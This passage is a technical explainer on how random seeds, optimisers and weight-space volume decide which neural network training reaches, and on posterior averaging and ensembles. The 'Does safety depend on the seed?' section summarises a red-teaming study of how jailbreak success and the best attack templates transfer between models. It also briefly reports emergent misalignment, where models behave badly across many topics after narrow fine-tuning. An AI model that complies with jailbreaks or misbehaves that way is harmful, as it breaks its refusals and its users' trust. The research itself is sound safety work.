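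This makes it possible to separate real differences from noise. If errors on n test images were fully independent across runs, the variance of test accuracy would be the sum of the individual images' variances, divided by n². That predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Jordan shows that the excess of the observed variance over this prediction, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance of accuracy on the underlying distribution. The resulting standard deviation is only 0.033 points, and it is about the same for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Most of the variation that Summers and Dinneen measured in their image classifier is probably also noise of this kind.

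So a developer who trains many networks and keeps the best scorer will usually gain nothing on new data. But Jordan's result concerns average accuracy, and the networks are still different functions that make roughly the same number of errors on different inputs. Jordan cites earlier work showing that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong, which here would be around 5 or 6 images in 100.

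There are exceptions. When Jordan trained for only 4 passes, the estimated real variation was 0.52 points. When he fine-tuned the language model BERT on a small dataset of sentence pairs, it was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger one, whose training was unstable. The exception most relevant to underspecification is distribution shift. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with sketches, the real variation between ImageNet classifiers was 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on ordinary test images. Jordan could not explain why, but the toy model offers a possible reason, since its solutions agree on inputs like the training data and differ only on unfamiliar ones.

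### Language models that differ only in the seed

*PolyPythias* compares training runs from ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Most runs of the same size reach similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but their individual answers agree less closely. The paper measures this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when all answers match. Kappa peaks at about 0.7 around step 1,000, falls to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stays there until training ends at step 143,000. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

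These small models do no better than guessing on several of the harder tests, so some of the disagreement must come from questions that no run answers reliably. The study suggests that the early peak arises because the models all start with the same wrong default, which means it isn't a sign of shared knowledge. Measured gender bias varies a lot between seeds, but the study attributes this more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias.

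Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers. Their loss spiked during training and they ended with lower accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that their outputs were also much further from those of the other seeds. Such runs are easier to catch than ordinary disagreement because the problem is visible in the loss.

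Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds at each size through training. Instead of comparing final answers, they compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token, at 4,662 positions in held-out text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They found four phases:

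- Until about step 16, the models give nearly uniform probabilities to all tokens and change very little.
- Between steps 16 and 256, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they move sharply apart as they begin to use the context.
- From about step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

The third phase is the most surprising, because the loss falls throughout, so each model gets closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from the other models. The smallest models never really reconverge and finish about as far apart as they began. They all began close to the uniform distribution, so they are not wildly different, but training has not brought them to a shared solution. Convergence also varies by token. The models end up fairly close on frequent tokens and on function words such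 as "the", but further apart than at the start on rare tokens.

Models with low enough loss would have to agree. For cross-entropy, a model's population loss exceeds the best possible loss by its average KL divergence from the true distribution. If two models are each within δ of the best possible loss, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities they give to any set of next tokens differ by at most √(2δ) on average. This bound is loose, since δ = 0.01 still allows a difference of 0.14, and it covers only text from the same distribution as the training data. The faster reconvergence of larger models suggests that frontier models might differ less on ordinary text, but the experiments stop at 410 million weights, so they can't show whether this is true.

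### Does safety depend on the seed?

Safety tests often use prompts unlike ordinary text, where one would expect seeds to matter more. Chang and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. They took models of about a billion weights that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

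For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between these rates across the prompts and corrected it for the noise from having only 20 samples. The average correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run and 0.811 for models with different pretraining seeds. Changing the dataset as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. For all 25 datasets, models that shared a pretraining run were more strongly correlated than models that shared only the dataset. The same was true for smaller models, and when two of the researchers labelled a sample of responses by hand. The same one of 91 attack templates worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the safety training, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

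A correlation of 0.811 is still high. When Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another with the same data but a different pretraining seed, the prompts were only about 7% less effective. The data also account for more of the variance between models in overall failure rate (49%) than the pretraining run does (32%). A red team that tests one model would therefore learn a good deal about others trained on the same data, but could easily be wrong about which attack is most dangerous to them.

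Fine-tuning can introduce variation of its own. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a one-billion-weight Llama model in the same way with different seeds gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. This was the most extreme case, and some of the range may come from randomness in the model's responses.

There is also some evidence that the data can dictate behaviour even when many weight vectors fit it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied the tendency of some models to behave badly across many topics after fine-tuning on a narrow task. It varied the learning schedule for one such task, looking for a solution with similar or lower training loss and better behaviour, and found no strong examples. However, this result covers only one task, and different schedules may all lead to the same part of weight space.

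### Which source of randomness matters most?

Studies of image classifiers disagree about whether the initial weights or the order of the data matter more. Jordan's review lists two that found a larger effect from the initial weights and one that found a larger effect from the data order. One of the first two found its effect only for learning rates below the best value. Jordan also reproduced Summers and Dinneen's result that a minimal change to one initial weight is enough to cause the full variation between training runs, but he found that the result depends on how long training lasts.

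There is little evidence for language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that the two sources of variation affect the loss almost equally. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, a blog post about training 163-million-weight models, reports a standard deviation in test loss of 0.012 when only the initial weights varied and 0.009 when only the randomness during training varied. With three runs in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. A more careful comparison is possible with PolyPythias, which includes several 160-million-weight runs that vary only the initial weights or only the data.

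It may not matter much which source of randomness one fixes. The blogger repeated a run with the same seed on a different machine of the same type, more than a month later, and got exactly the same weights. But when Chang and colleagues repeated one of the pretraining runs twice on their own hardware and software, with its original seed and the same initial weights, the results differed. The jailbreaks that worked on the new models matched those for the original, and for each other, barely better than if the seeds had been different.

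## What decides which solution a run reaches

When several weight vectors fit the data equally well, something in the training procedure other than the loss must determine which one a run reaches. In the a b x model, we can work out exactly what that is.

### The start and the noise

If the steps are tiny, the weights move almost continuously downhill, a limit that researchers call gradient flow. Writing r for ab − 1, the weights change at the rates

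da/dt = −r b and db/dt = −r a

The rate of change of a² is 2a times da/dt, or −2abr, and b² changes at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. Each value of a² − b² corresponds to one point on each branch of the hyperbola ab = 1, so the starting point determines where the run ends. A run from (2, 0.1) has a² − b² = 3.99 and ends at about (2.06, 0.49). A run from (0.5, 0.1) has a² − b² = 0.24 and ends at about (1.06, 0.94).

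Real training uses finite steps and random batches, and both break the conservation law. Let g be the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product ab. One SGD step with learning rate e replaces a by a − e g b and b by b − e g a. When we square both and subtract, the terms containing ab cancel:

new (a² − b²) = (1 − e²g²) × old (a² − b²)

Whatever the sign of g, a step that is not too large brings a² and b² closer together. If the labels are exact, g vanishes once ab = 1, so the weights stop moving and the run ends close to where gradient flow would have taken it. Noisy labels keep g fluctuating even on the hyperbola, so a² and b² continue to get closer. Suppose each label is x plus noise of variance 1, and each batch holds one example. On the hyperbola, g² then averages 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, a² − b² halves roughly every 7,000 steps, and the weights move along the curve until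 they fluctuate around (1, 1).

Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version of this "law of balance" for any loss with a rescaling symmetry. In their continuous-time form, the gap between a² and b² decays at the rate (e/S) × Var(g), where e is the learning rate and S is the batch size, so a higher learning rate or a smaller batch shrinks the gap faster. Weight decay adds to this rate. Between layers with many weights, the law balances the gradient noise but not necessarily the sizes of the weights. When they trained a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units, the sizes of the two layers became only roughly equal, while the noise terms balanced closely.

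If we instead add independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to a and b, the weights wander ever further along the hyperbola, because the loss is constant along it. SGD's noise comes from gradients, which never point along the curve. This difference is one reason SGD does not simply sample from the posterior, as a later section explains.

### Flat and sharp minima

The balanced solution is also the flattest. In this model the sharpness, or curvature of the loss in the steepest direction, equals a² + b² at every solution. It is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

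The learning rate alone can rule out sharp solutions. Near a solution, a gradient step multiplies the error ab − 1 by about 1 − e(a² + b²), where e is the learning rate. If e(a² + b²) is greater than 2, the error changes sign and grows at each step. A run with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore cannot settle at a solution with a sharpness above 20, such as (10, 0.1). The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* reports that such instabilities favour flatter solutions in neural networks too.

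Many researchers think that flat minima generalise better. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, review two reasons. The first is that the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded with little effect on the loss, so they have a shorter description, and models with short descriptions tend to generalise. The second is that if small changes to the weights leave the training examples correctly classified, the boundaries between classes probably lie some distance from those examples. Experiments with different batch sizes support the connection between flatness and generalisation.

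The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the second pair is 50 times as sharp. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling can make a minimum of a ReLU network as sharp as one likes without changing any output, so raw sharpness cannot determine how well a network generalises. Normalising the weights layer by layer before measuring sharpness partly solves this problem.

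Fan and colleagues also found a more direct counterexample. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each solution, they measured how far the weights could move in 500 random directions before the training loss on a small subset exceeded 0.1. The networks trained on that subset alone had the largest low-loss regions and the worst test accuracy. Those trained on more data also fitted the subset, but their low-loss regions were much smaller. Sharp solutions that generalise well therefore exist even for the small dataset, but training on it does not reach them. As the dataset grows, the low-loss regions around flat solutions shrink faster than those around sharp ones, so the regions around the better solutions become relatively large.

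### The optimiser's bias

One explanation for why training finds solutions that generalise is implicit bias, an optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others even though the loss does not favour them. The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* describes this explanation as widely believed but says the theory is still limited. The best-known theorem, by Soudry and colleagues, covers linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) summarises the result as SGD converging to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example.

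The two-input model from the previous section shows how an optimiser can change the function as well as the weights. In that model, x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data. As before, plain gradient descent preserves w₁ − w₂, so a run that starts at w = (0.01, 0.0001) ends at about (0.505, 0.495). If the model is instead written as u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ and starts from the same function, with u = (0.1, 0.01), gradient descent preserves the ratio u₁/u₂ and ends with 99% of the output coming from x₁. Adam without its running averages moves every weight by the same amount at each step. On the squared model, it ends with about 56% of the output coming from x₁. On the input (1, 0), the three trained networks output about 0.50, 0.99 and 0.56, although all three runs started from the same function and fitted the same data.

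This toy model has no batch noise, and experiments suggest that batch noise matters less than one might expect. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) trained each of three networks on 10,000 MNIST images, once with small batches and once with full-batch gradients, which have no such noise. Small batches raised test accuracy from 97.75% to 98.52% for one network, from 96.89% to 98.41% for another, and hardly at all for the third. Wu and colleagues also constructed bad solutions by adding misleading examples to the training set. These networks fitted the original training data but could do about as badly as guessing on the test set. Noise improved accuracy by only one or two points, so it cannot explain why ordinary training avoids such solutions.

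### The volume hypothesis

Wu and colleagues proposed that solutions that generalise well have far larger basins of attraction than those that generalise poorly, so a random start almost always leads to a good solution. Chiang and colleagues later gave the idea its current name, the volume hypothesis. In their version, good solutions fill most of the low-loss volume of weight space, and the optimiser's bias towards particular solutions is secondary.

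Good functions have more volume partly because an architecture gives some functions many more weight vectors than others. In the one-weight model c x, if we draw c uniformly between −1 and 1, the slope lies within 0.1 of zero 10% of the time. In the deeper model a b x, if we draw a and b in the same way, the slope ab lies within 0.1 of zero 33% of the time. Both models can produce the same slopes, but nearly constant functions take up about three times as much of the volume in the deeper one.

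The more of weight space the correct function occupies, the fewer examples are enough to ensure that most networks fitting them generalise. Let p be the fraction of allowed weight vectors that compute the correct function. A network that errs on more than a fraction t of inputs has a chance of at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−tn), of fitting n independent examples. The correct networks always fit. So if we pick at random among the weight vectors that fit, the chance of getting a network with error above t is at most exp(−tn)/p. Once n is well above log(1/p)/t, nearly all the volume of weight vectors that fit has error of at most t.

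To see how large p is, suppose a network with w units per layer can compute the target. We can embed it in a wider network with W units per layer and D layers. The w useful units must receive no input from the spare ones, which fixes about wWD weights. The weights into the spare units can take any value. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, the large network has about 9 million weights, but the embedding fixes only about 100,000.

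Earlier proofs for deep networks required weights from a fixed set of values, because requiring a continuous weight to be exactly zero leaves a set of solutions with no volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove this restriction by showing that the small network tolerates slight changes to its weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error is wdWD/n, where d is the depth of the small network. In the case above, it still requires hundreds of thousands of examples. They also allow for wrong labels, but if a constant fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound becomes roughly Wε. For a network 1,000 units wide, this bound guarantees something only when fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

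The theorem is about a weight vector drawn uniformly from those that fit the data. It shows that an optimiser does not need a helpful bias in these cases. It leaves open whether real optimisers have one and whether real targets have such small explanations.

### Guessing the weights

The most direct test is to draw random weight vectors, discard those that misclassify any training example, and see how the rest do on new data. Chiang and colleagues called this guess-and-check. They found that the remaining networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD when both had similar loss after normalising for the size of the weights.

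Peleg and Hein repeated the test and found a problem with the initial weights in the SGD runs. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each one uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Such large weights give large outputs, so by the time the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss is already tiny and the gradients have almost vanished. SGD then stops with the class boundary still close to the examples.

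With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guess-and-check gave an average test accuracy of 82.8%. SGD gave 83.6% with Chiang and colleagues' initial weights and 96.3% with a standard initialisation. Changing the initialisation made no difference to guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted every training image. Further training still improved the networks' test accuracy in almost every case.

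They then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better with SGD, but width made almost no difference with guess-and-check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from a bias of the optimiser. Extra layers made results worse with guess-and-check and either worse or no different with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for very small datasets. But Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training images, because a function that guessed between two classes at random would fit 32 labels only once in about 4 billion tries. If the argument in the previous section is right, volume should favour good solutions only when there are enough examples.

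### Counting networks by accuracy

Methods from statistical physics can estimate volumes too small for random guessing to find. The Wang–Landau algorithm, for example, takes a random walk through weight space and keeps a running estimate of the volume at each level of accuracy. It raises a level's estimate at every visit and is less likely to move to levels with high estimates. Eventually it visits all levels about equally often, and the estimates then give the levels' relative volumes. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the algorithm to a small network that classifies points on spirals, and found that typical networks with no training errors had very high test accuracy.

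Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used a related method on four tasks. Typical low-loss networks generally matched or beat those that SGD found, the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports a larger advantage in narrower networks, so extrapolating to very wide ones is risky.

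Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that dataset size explained the disagreement, because Yang and colleagues had used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to count networks by training and test accuracy, for ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Every weight in their networks is +1 or −1. The base network has 75,958 weights, the deeper one 76,282 and the wider one 151,862. Their second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, has pictures of clothing instead of digits.

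The table gives the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors, then the average accuracy after SGD, with SGD's lead in brackets. Accuracies are in percent, and leads are in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 (27.4) | 66.6 / 78.3 (11.7) | 75.0 / 81.7 (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 (16.7) | 70.5 / 77.0 (6.5) | 72.9 / 80.0 (7.1) |
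| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 (27.1) | 68.7 / 83.6 (14.9) | 77.1 / 87.3 (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 (24.6) | 62.1 / 69.4 (7.3) | 67.3 / 75.7 (8.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 (17.5) | 61.5 / 67.6 (6.1) | 65.6 / 72.4 (6.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 (25.6) | 62.0 / 76.9 (14.9) | 68.1 / 79.8 (11.7) |

SGD's lead over random sampling shrinks in every row between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 it shrinks in three rows and grows slightly in the other three, and at 600 it is still 6.7 to 11.7 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. The claim about scarce data seems well supported, but the claim about volume is less certain, partly because a lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%. Measured by relative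 error, SGD's advantage grew for the wider network on MNIST, from 39% fewer errors than random sampling with 30 images to 45% fewer with 600.

"SGD" here means Adam on small batches, with a method called BinaryConnect that keeps a real-valued copy of each weight for the updates. Pakman and colleagues also trained with full-batch gradients, which gave higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 cases. Batch noise is therefore unlikely to explain gradient training's lead in these experiments.

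Gradient training can also reach a solution that is worse than a typical one. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later generalises. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass, with the optimiser trapping the weights in a solution that doesn't generalise. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) studied networks that had learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise new, noisy data. Typical networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%.

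### The odds of drawing a language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely random initial weights are to already behave like Pythia 31M, a trained language model with about 31 million weights. Specifically, they estimated the probability of landing in a region around the trained weights where the next-token probabilities stay within an average KL divergence of 0.01 of the trained model's. They put it at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), a number with 360 million zeros.

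The estimated probability is this small largely because there are so many weights. Spread evenly across them, it is about 1 in 400 billion per weight. The true probability is almost certainly higher, because the method measures how far the trained weights can move in random directions before the behaviour changes, and random directions usually miss the few in which they can move furthest.

The figure alone is not evidence against the volume hypothesis, because a bad solution could be even less probable. To compare them, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and a "poisoned" version that they also trained to do badly on certain held-out images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume. Fan and colleagues likewise found that adding wrongly labelled images, even about 3% of the training set, noticeably reduced the volume of the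 resulting solution. These results fit the hypothesis, but they compare ordinary solutions with deliberately bad ones, so they are weaker evidence about which of two solutions ordinary training would reach.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version of the hypothesis, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. Within one basin, SGD concentrates the weights faster in steep directions than in flat ones, so the resulting distribution doesn't match the posterior. In their weaker version, which applies only between basins, the probability of ending in a basin's low-loss region is proportional to the basin's share of the initial distribution.

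The a b x model shows how the distribution of SGD solutions can differ from the posterior. With small steps, a run ends on the positive branch of the hyperbola if a + b starts above zero, and on the negative branch if it starts below zero. A symmetric initial distribution therefore sends half of the runs to each branch, as the weaker version predicts. But with noisy labels, SGD runs collect near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while the posterior spreads along both branches.

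For two low-loss regions A and B of a larger network, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds as

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio)

The first term compares how much of the initial distribution lies in each region. The second measures how much training favours one region beyond what its volume would predict. Under the strong version, the second term is zero for regions with the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose also endorse a more modest claim, that the first term is larger than the second, which still allows the optimiser to matter. They suggest, for example, that Adam may generalise worse than SGD because its rescaled steps partly undo the architecture's bias towards simple functions, though they don't test this.

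### The limits of these tests

The tests that compare typical solutions with trained ones use small networks, and neither Peleg and Hein nor Pakman and colleagues used more than 600 training images. The tests also mostly use networks that classify every training example correctly. Large language models never come close to zero loss, so the problem of choosing among perfect fits hardly arises for them. Their training could still favour one of several functions that agree on ordinary text and differ elsewhere, but most of these studies measure average test accuracy, which would not reveal this.

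Volume also depends on how one writes down the weights, as the comparison of c x with a b x showed. In the a b x model, the strip of nearly correct weights along the hyperbola has infinite area because it narrows too slowly as it extends. Getting a finite volume requires limiting the weights or assigning them a probability distribution, and the result depends on that choice. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection therefore applies to many measures of volume as well as to sharpness. Some local measures avoid part of the problem. For example, one can measure the low-loss area reachable from a point along straight lines that stay in the low-loss region. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 preserves areas and straight lines, so this area is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

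A defender of the volume hypothesis can reply that the parametrisation should matter, because it is part of the architecture and gradient descent depends on it too. That seems right, and it makes the distribution of initial weights a natural choice for measuring volume. But it also means that volume depends on the parametrisation as well as the function. Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct measurement, which is to estimate the probability of drawing initial weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. This would be very close to the probability that training produces the behaviour, so it would include the optimiser's bias as well as the architecture's.

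## Averaging over many weight vectors: posteriors and ensembles

A developer does not have to choose one of the many weight vectors that fit the data. Bayesian statistics keeps them all and averages their predictions, giving each weight vector w an influence proportional to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is a new input, y a possible answer and D the training data. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so in practice one draws some weight vectors from the posterior, runs each network on x, and takes the plain average of their predictions. More probable vectors turn up more often in the sample, so they count for more in the average.

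When the loss is cross-entropy, averaging the probabilities predicted by several networks never gives a higher loss than the average of their individual losses, because minus the logarithm is a convex function. Suppose two networks give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. The averaged prediction can still do worse than the best network, as it does here. This result holds for any collection of networks, so good results from averaging are not in themselves evidence that the collection resembles a posterior.

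### Predictions average, weights do not

In the a b x model, averaging the predictions of networks sampled from the posterior works, but averaging their weights does not. The likelihood depends only on the product ab, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero gives (a, b) and (−a, −b) the same density, so the two vectors are equally probable under the posterior and the mean of the weights is (0, 0). A network with those weights outputs zero for every input. With 100 examples and unit noise, however, nearly every sample from the posterior has a slope between 0.7 and 1.3, and the average slope is about 0.99.

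The MAP estimate, the single most probable vector, also has a slope of 0.99 here, so the average prediction is hardly any better. But the posterior also gives the uncertainty in the slope, a standard deviation of about 0.1. At x = 1 this makes almost no difference, because the noise in the labels is ten times as large. At x = 20 it contributes a standard deviation of 2, so the Bayesian prediction has a total standard deviation of about 2.2, while the MAP network's is still 1. Averaging matters most where the weight vectors that fit the data disagree, which is often on inputs unlike the training examples.

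### The posterior weighs regions, not points

The MAP estimate has the highest posterior density, but any single point has zero probability. A region's probability is its average density multiplied by its volume, and in many dimensions the volume usually matters more. For example, a standard Gaussian over 79,400 weights has its peak at the origin, but nearly every draw from it lies about 282 units away (the square root of 79,400).

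To compare two regions of low loss, we need to know how much posterior probability each contains. Let L be the lowest loss in a region and λ its local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent in the volume law V(ε) ∝ ε^λ. A weight vector whose loss exceeds L by ε has its likelihood reduced by a factor of exp(−nε), so most of the region's probability comes from vectors within about 1/n of the lowest loss. Their likelihood is roughly exp(−nL), and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy:

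F ≈ n L + λ log n

The approximation leaves out constants and terms that grow more slowly than log n. A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability, and the odds of region A over region B are exp(F_B − F_A).

Suppose region A is simpler, with an LLC 40 lower than B's, but its loss is 0.001 higher. The posterior puts more weight on A as long as 0.001 n is less than 40 log n, which holds up to about 527,000 examples. The formula gives odds of more than 10¹⁵⁶ to 1 for A at 100,000 examples, and more than 10¹⁹⁴ to 1 for B at a million. Near the crossover, every 5,000 extra examples multiply the odds in favour of B by about 100, so the posterior shifts from A to B quite suddenly as data accumulate. The omitted constants would move the crossover, but even a factor of e¹⁰ in the odds would move it by only about 11,000 examples.

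If two regions have exactly the same loss, the LLC determines which one the posterior favors. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) describe the posterior as concentrating, for large n, in regions that the LLC determines to leading order. But SGD need not end up in different regions in the same proportions as the posterior.

### One region: Laplace and SWAG

The posterior approximations that take the least computation start from a trained network and fit a Gaussian around its weights. The Laplace approximation sets the Gaussian's width in each direction from the curvature of the log posterior at the trained weights, so flatter directions get more spread. For a network with d weights, the full matrix of curvatures has d² entries, or about 6.3 billion for 79,400 weights. Arbel and colleagues describe ways to shrink it, such as keeping only the block for each layer or treating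 only a subset of the weights as uncertain.

The a b x model shows how the Laplace approximation can go wrong. With 100 examples and the Gaussian prior, the curvature at the MAP estimate is 198 across the hyperbola and only 2 along it. The approximation is therefore a long, thin ellipse that touches the hyperbola but does not follow its curve. The slope falls to 0.74 at one standard deviation along the ellipse and to about zero at two. The average slope over the whole Gaussian is 0.74 instead of 0.99, and more data would not fix this, since the average tends to 0.75 as n grows.

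A common remedy is to replace the network with its linear approximation at the trained weights before making predictions. In this example, that restores the correct average slope and a standard deviation of 0.1. The Gaussian still covers only one branch of the hyperbola, which does not matter here because both branches compute the same functions. In a larger network, another region could contain different functions, and a Gaussian around one solution would not cover them.

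Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) continues SGD from the trained weights with a higher learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weight vectors that SGD visits, as Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humble your Overconfident Networks*. This needs no table of curvatures, but the Gaussian's spread reflects how SGD moves and may not match the posterior's.

Variational inference optimises the Gaussian to be as close as possible to the posterior. The usual "mean-field" version treats all the weights as independent, so it describes the a b x posterior poorly, because a large a requires a small b. According to Arbel and colleagues, variational methods also tend to settle on a single mode of the posterior.

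### Long chains: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It treats the weight vector as the position of a particle on a landscape of height

U(w) = n Lₙ(w) − log φ(w)

where φ is the prior. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates frictionless motion for a fixed time, and proposes the endpoint as the next sample. In an exact simulation, the total of height and kinetic energy would stay constant. With finite steps it changes slightly, so the algorithm accepts the endpoint with probability min(1, exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the increase in total energy. Otherwise it repeats the old position. If the chain runs long enough, its samples follow the exact posterior.

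The first realistic test of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on modern networks came from Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips to sample the weights of a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. Each proposal took 70,248 steps, and each step needed the gradient on all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each, leaving 720. This required about 61 million passes through the data. They wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and did not suggest using HMC in practice.

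Izmailov and colleagues used R-hat, a standard diagnostic, to check whether the chains had explored the same distribution. R-hat compares the variance across all chains with the average variance within each one. A value near 1 means that a single chain covers about the same range as all of them together. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the network's output probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews. For the weights, most R-hat values were small, but some were very large.

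This combination makes sense in the a b x model. A chain near (1, 1) and a chain near (−1, −1) have different weights, yet both sample slopes near 1. Differences in the weights do no harm if they come only from symmetries like this one. In the larger network, we cannot be sure symmetries are the whole explanation, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that most of the posterior could lie in undiscovered regions.

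### Several regions: deep ensembles

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles of separately trained networks as a much simpler way to estimate uncertainty. Arbel and colleagues report that these "deep ensembles" typically outperform carefully designed Bayesian approximations. Fort and colleagues proposed in 2019 that this happens because separate runs reach different regions of weight space. Networks from different regions differ more in the functions they compute than the networks that most methods find around a single solution. Methods that collect several networks from one run need less computation, but they generally predict less well.

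HMC results complicate this explanation. Izmailov and colleagues found that predictions from a single chain varied almost as much as those from several chains, although the single chain was very unlikely to have jumped between isolated regions. Low-loss regions are apparently large and varied, as the work on mode connectivity suggested. A Gaussian around one network may lack variety because it covers too little of the region, or the wrong parts of it.

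The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 in percent. "Agreement" is the share of ordinary test images on which a method chooses the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, it is the agreement between one chain and the other two. SGLD, which the next section explains, is a sampler that adds noise to SGD and needs less computation than HMC. The last column gives accuracy on images with artificial corruptions such as noise.

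| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 |
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 |

The ensemble achieves about four-fifths of HMC's improvement over a single network with a tiny fraction of the computation. However, none of these networks used data augmentation, the random changes to training images that practitioners normally rely on. In another group's experiments, a single similar 20-layer network trained by ordinary SGD with augmentation and the full 50,000 training images reached 92.2%, which is better than HMC, the most faithful posterior average available.

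HMC's result on corrupted images is harder to explain, because people often recommend Bayesian methods for this kind of problem. Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, point to weights that the training data don't constrain. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it never affect the training loss, so their posterior is as spread out as their prior. When a corrupted image makes that pixel grey, those random weights affect the output. SGD with weight decay would have shrunk them towards zero. In a set of photographs, a pixel is rarely black in every image, but some combinations of pixels may vary so little that the same thing happens.

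### Is an ensemble an approximate posterior?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an essentially non-Bayesian method. Others, including Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson, regard them as a form of Bayesian model averaging. Arbel and colleagues describe the ensemble as a very rough Monte Carlo estimate of the posterior average.

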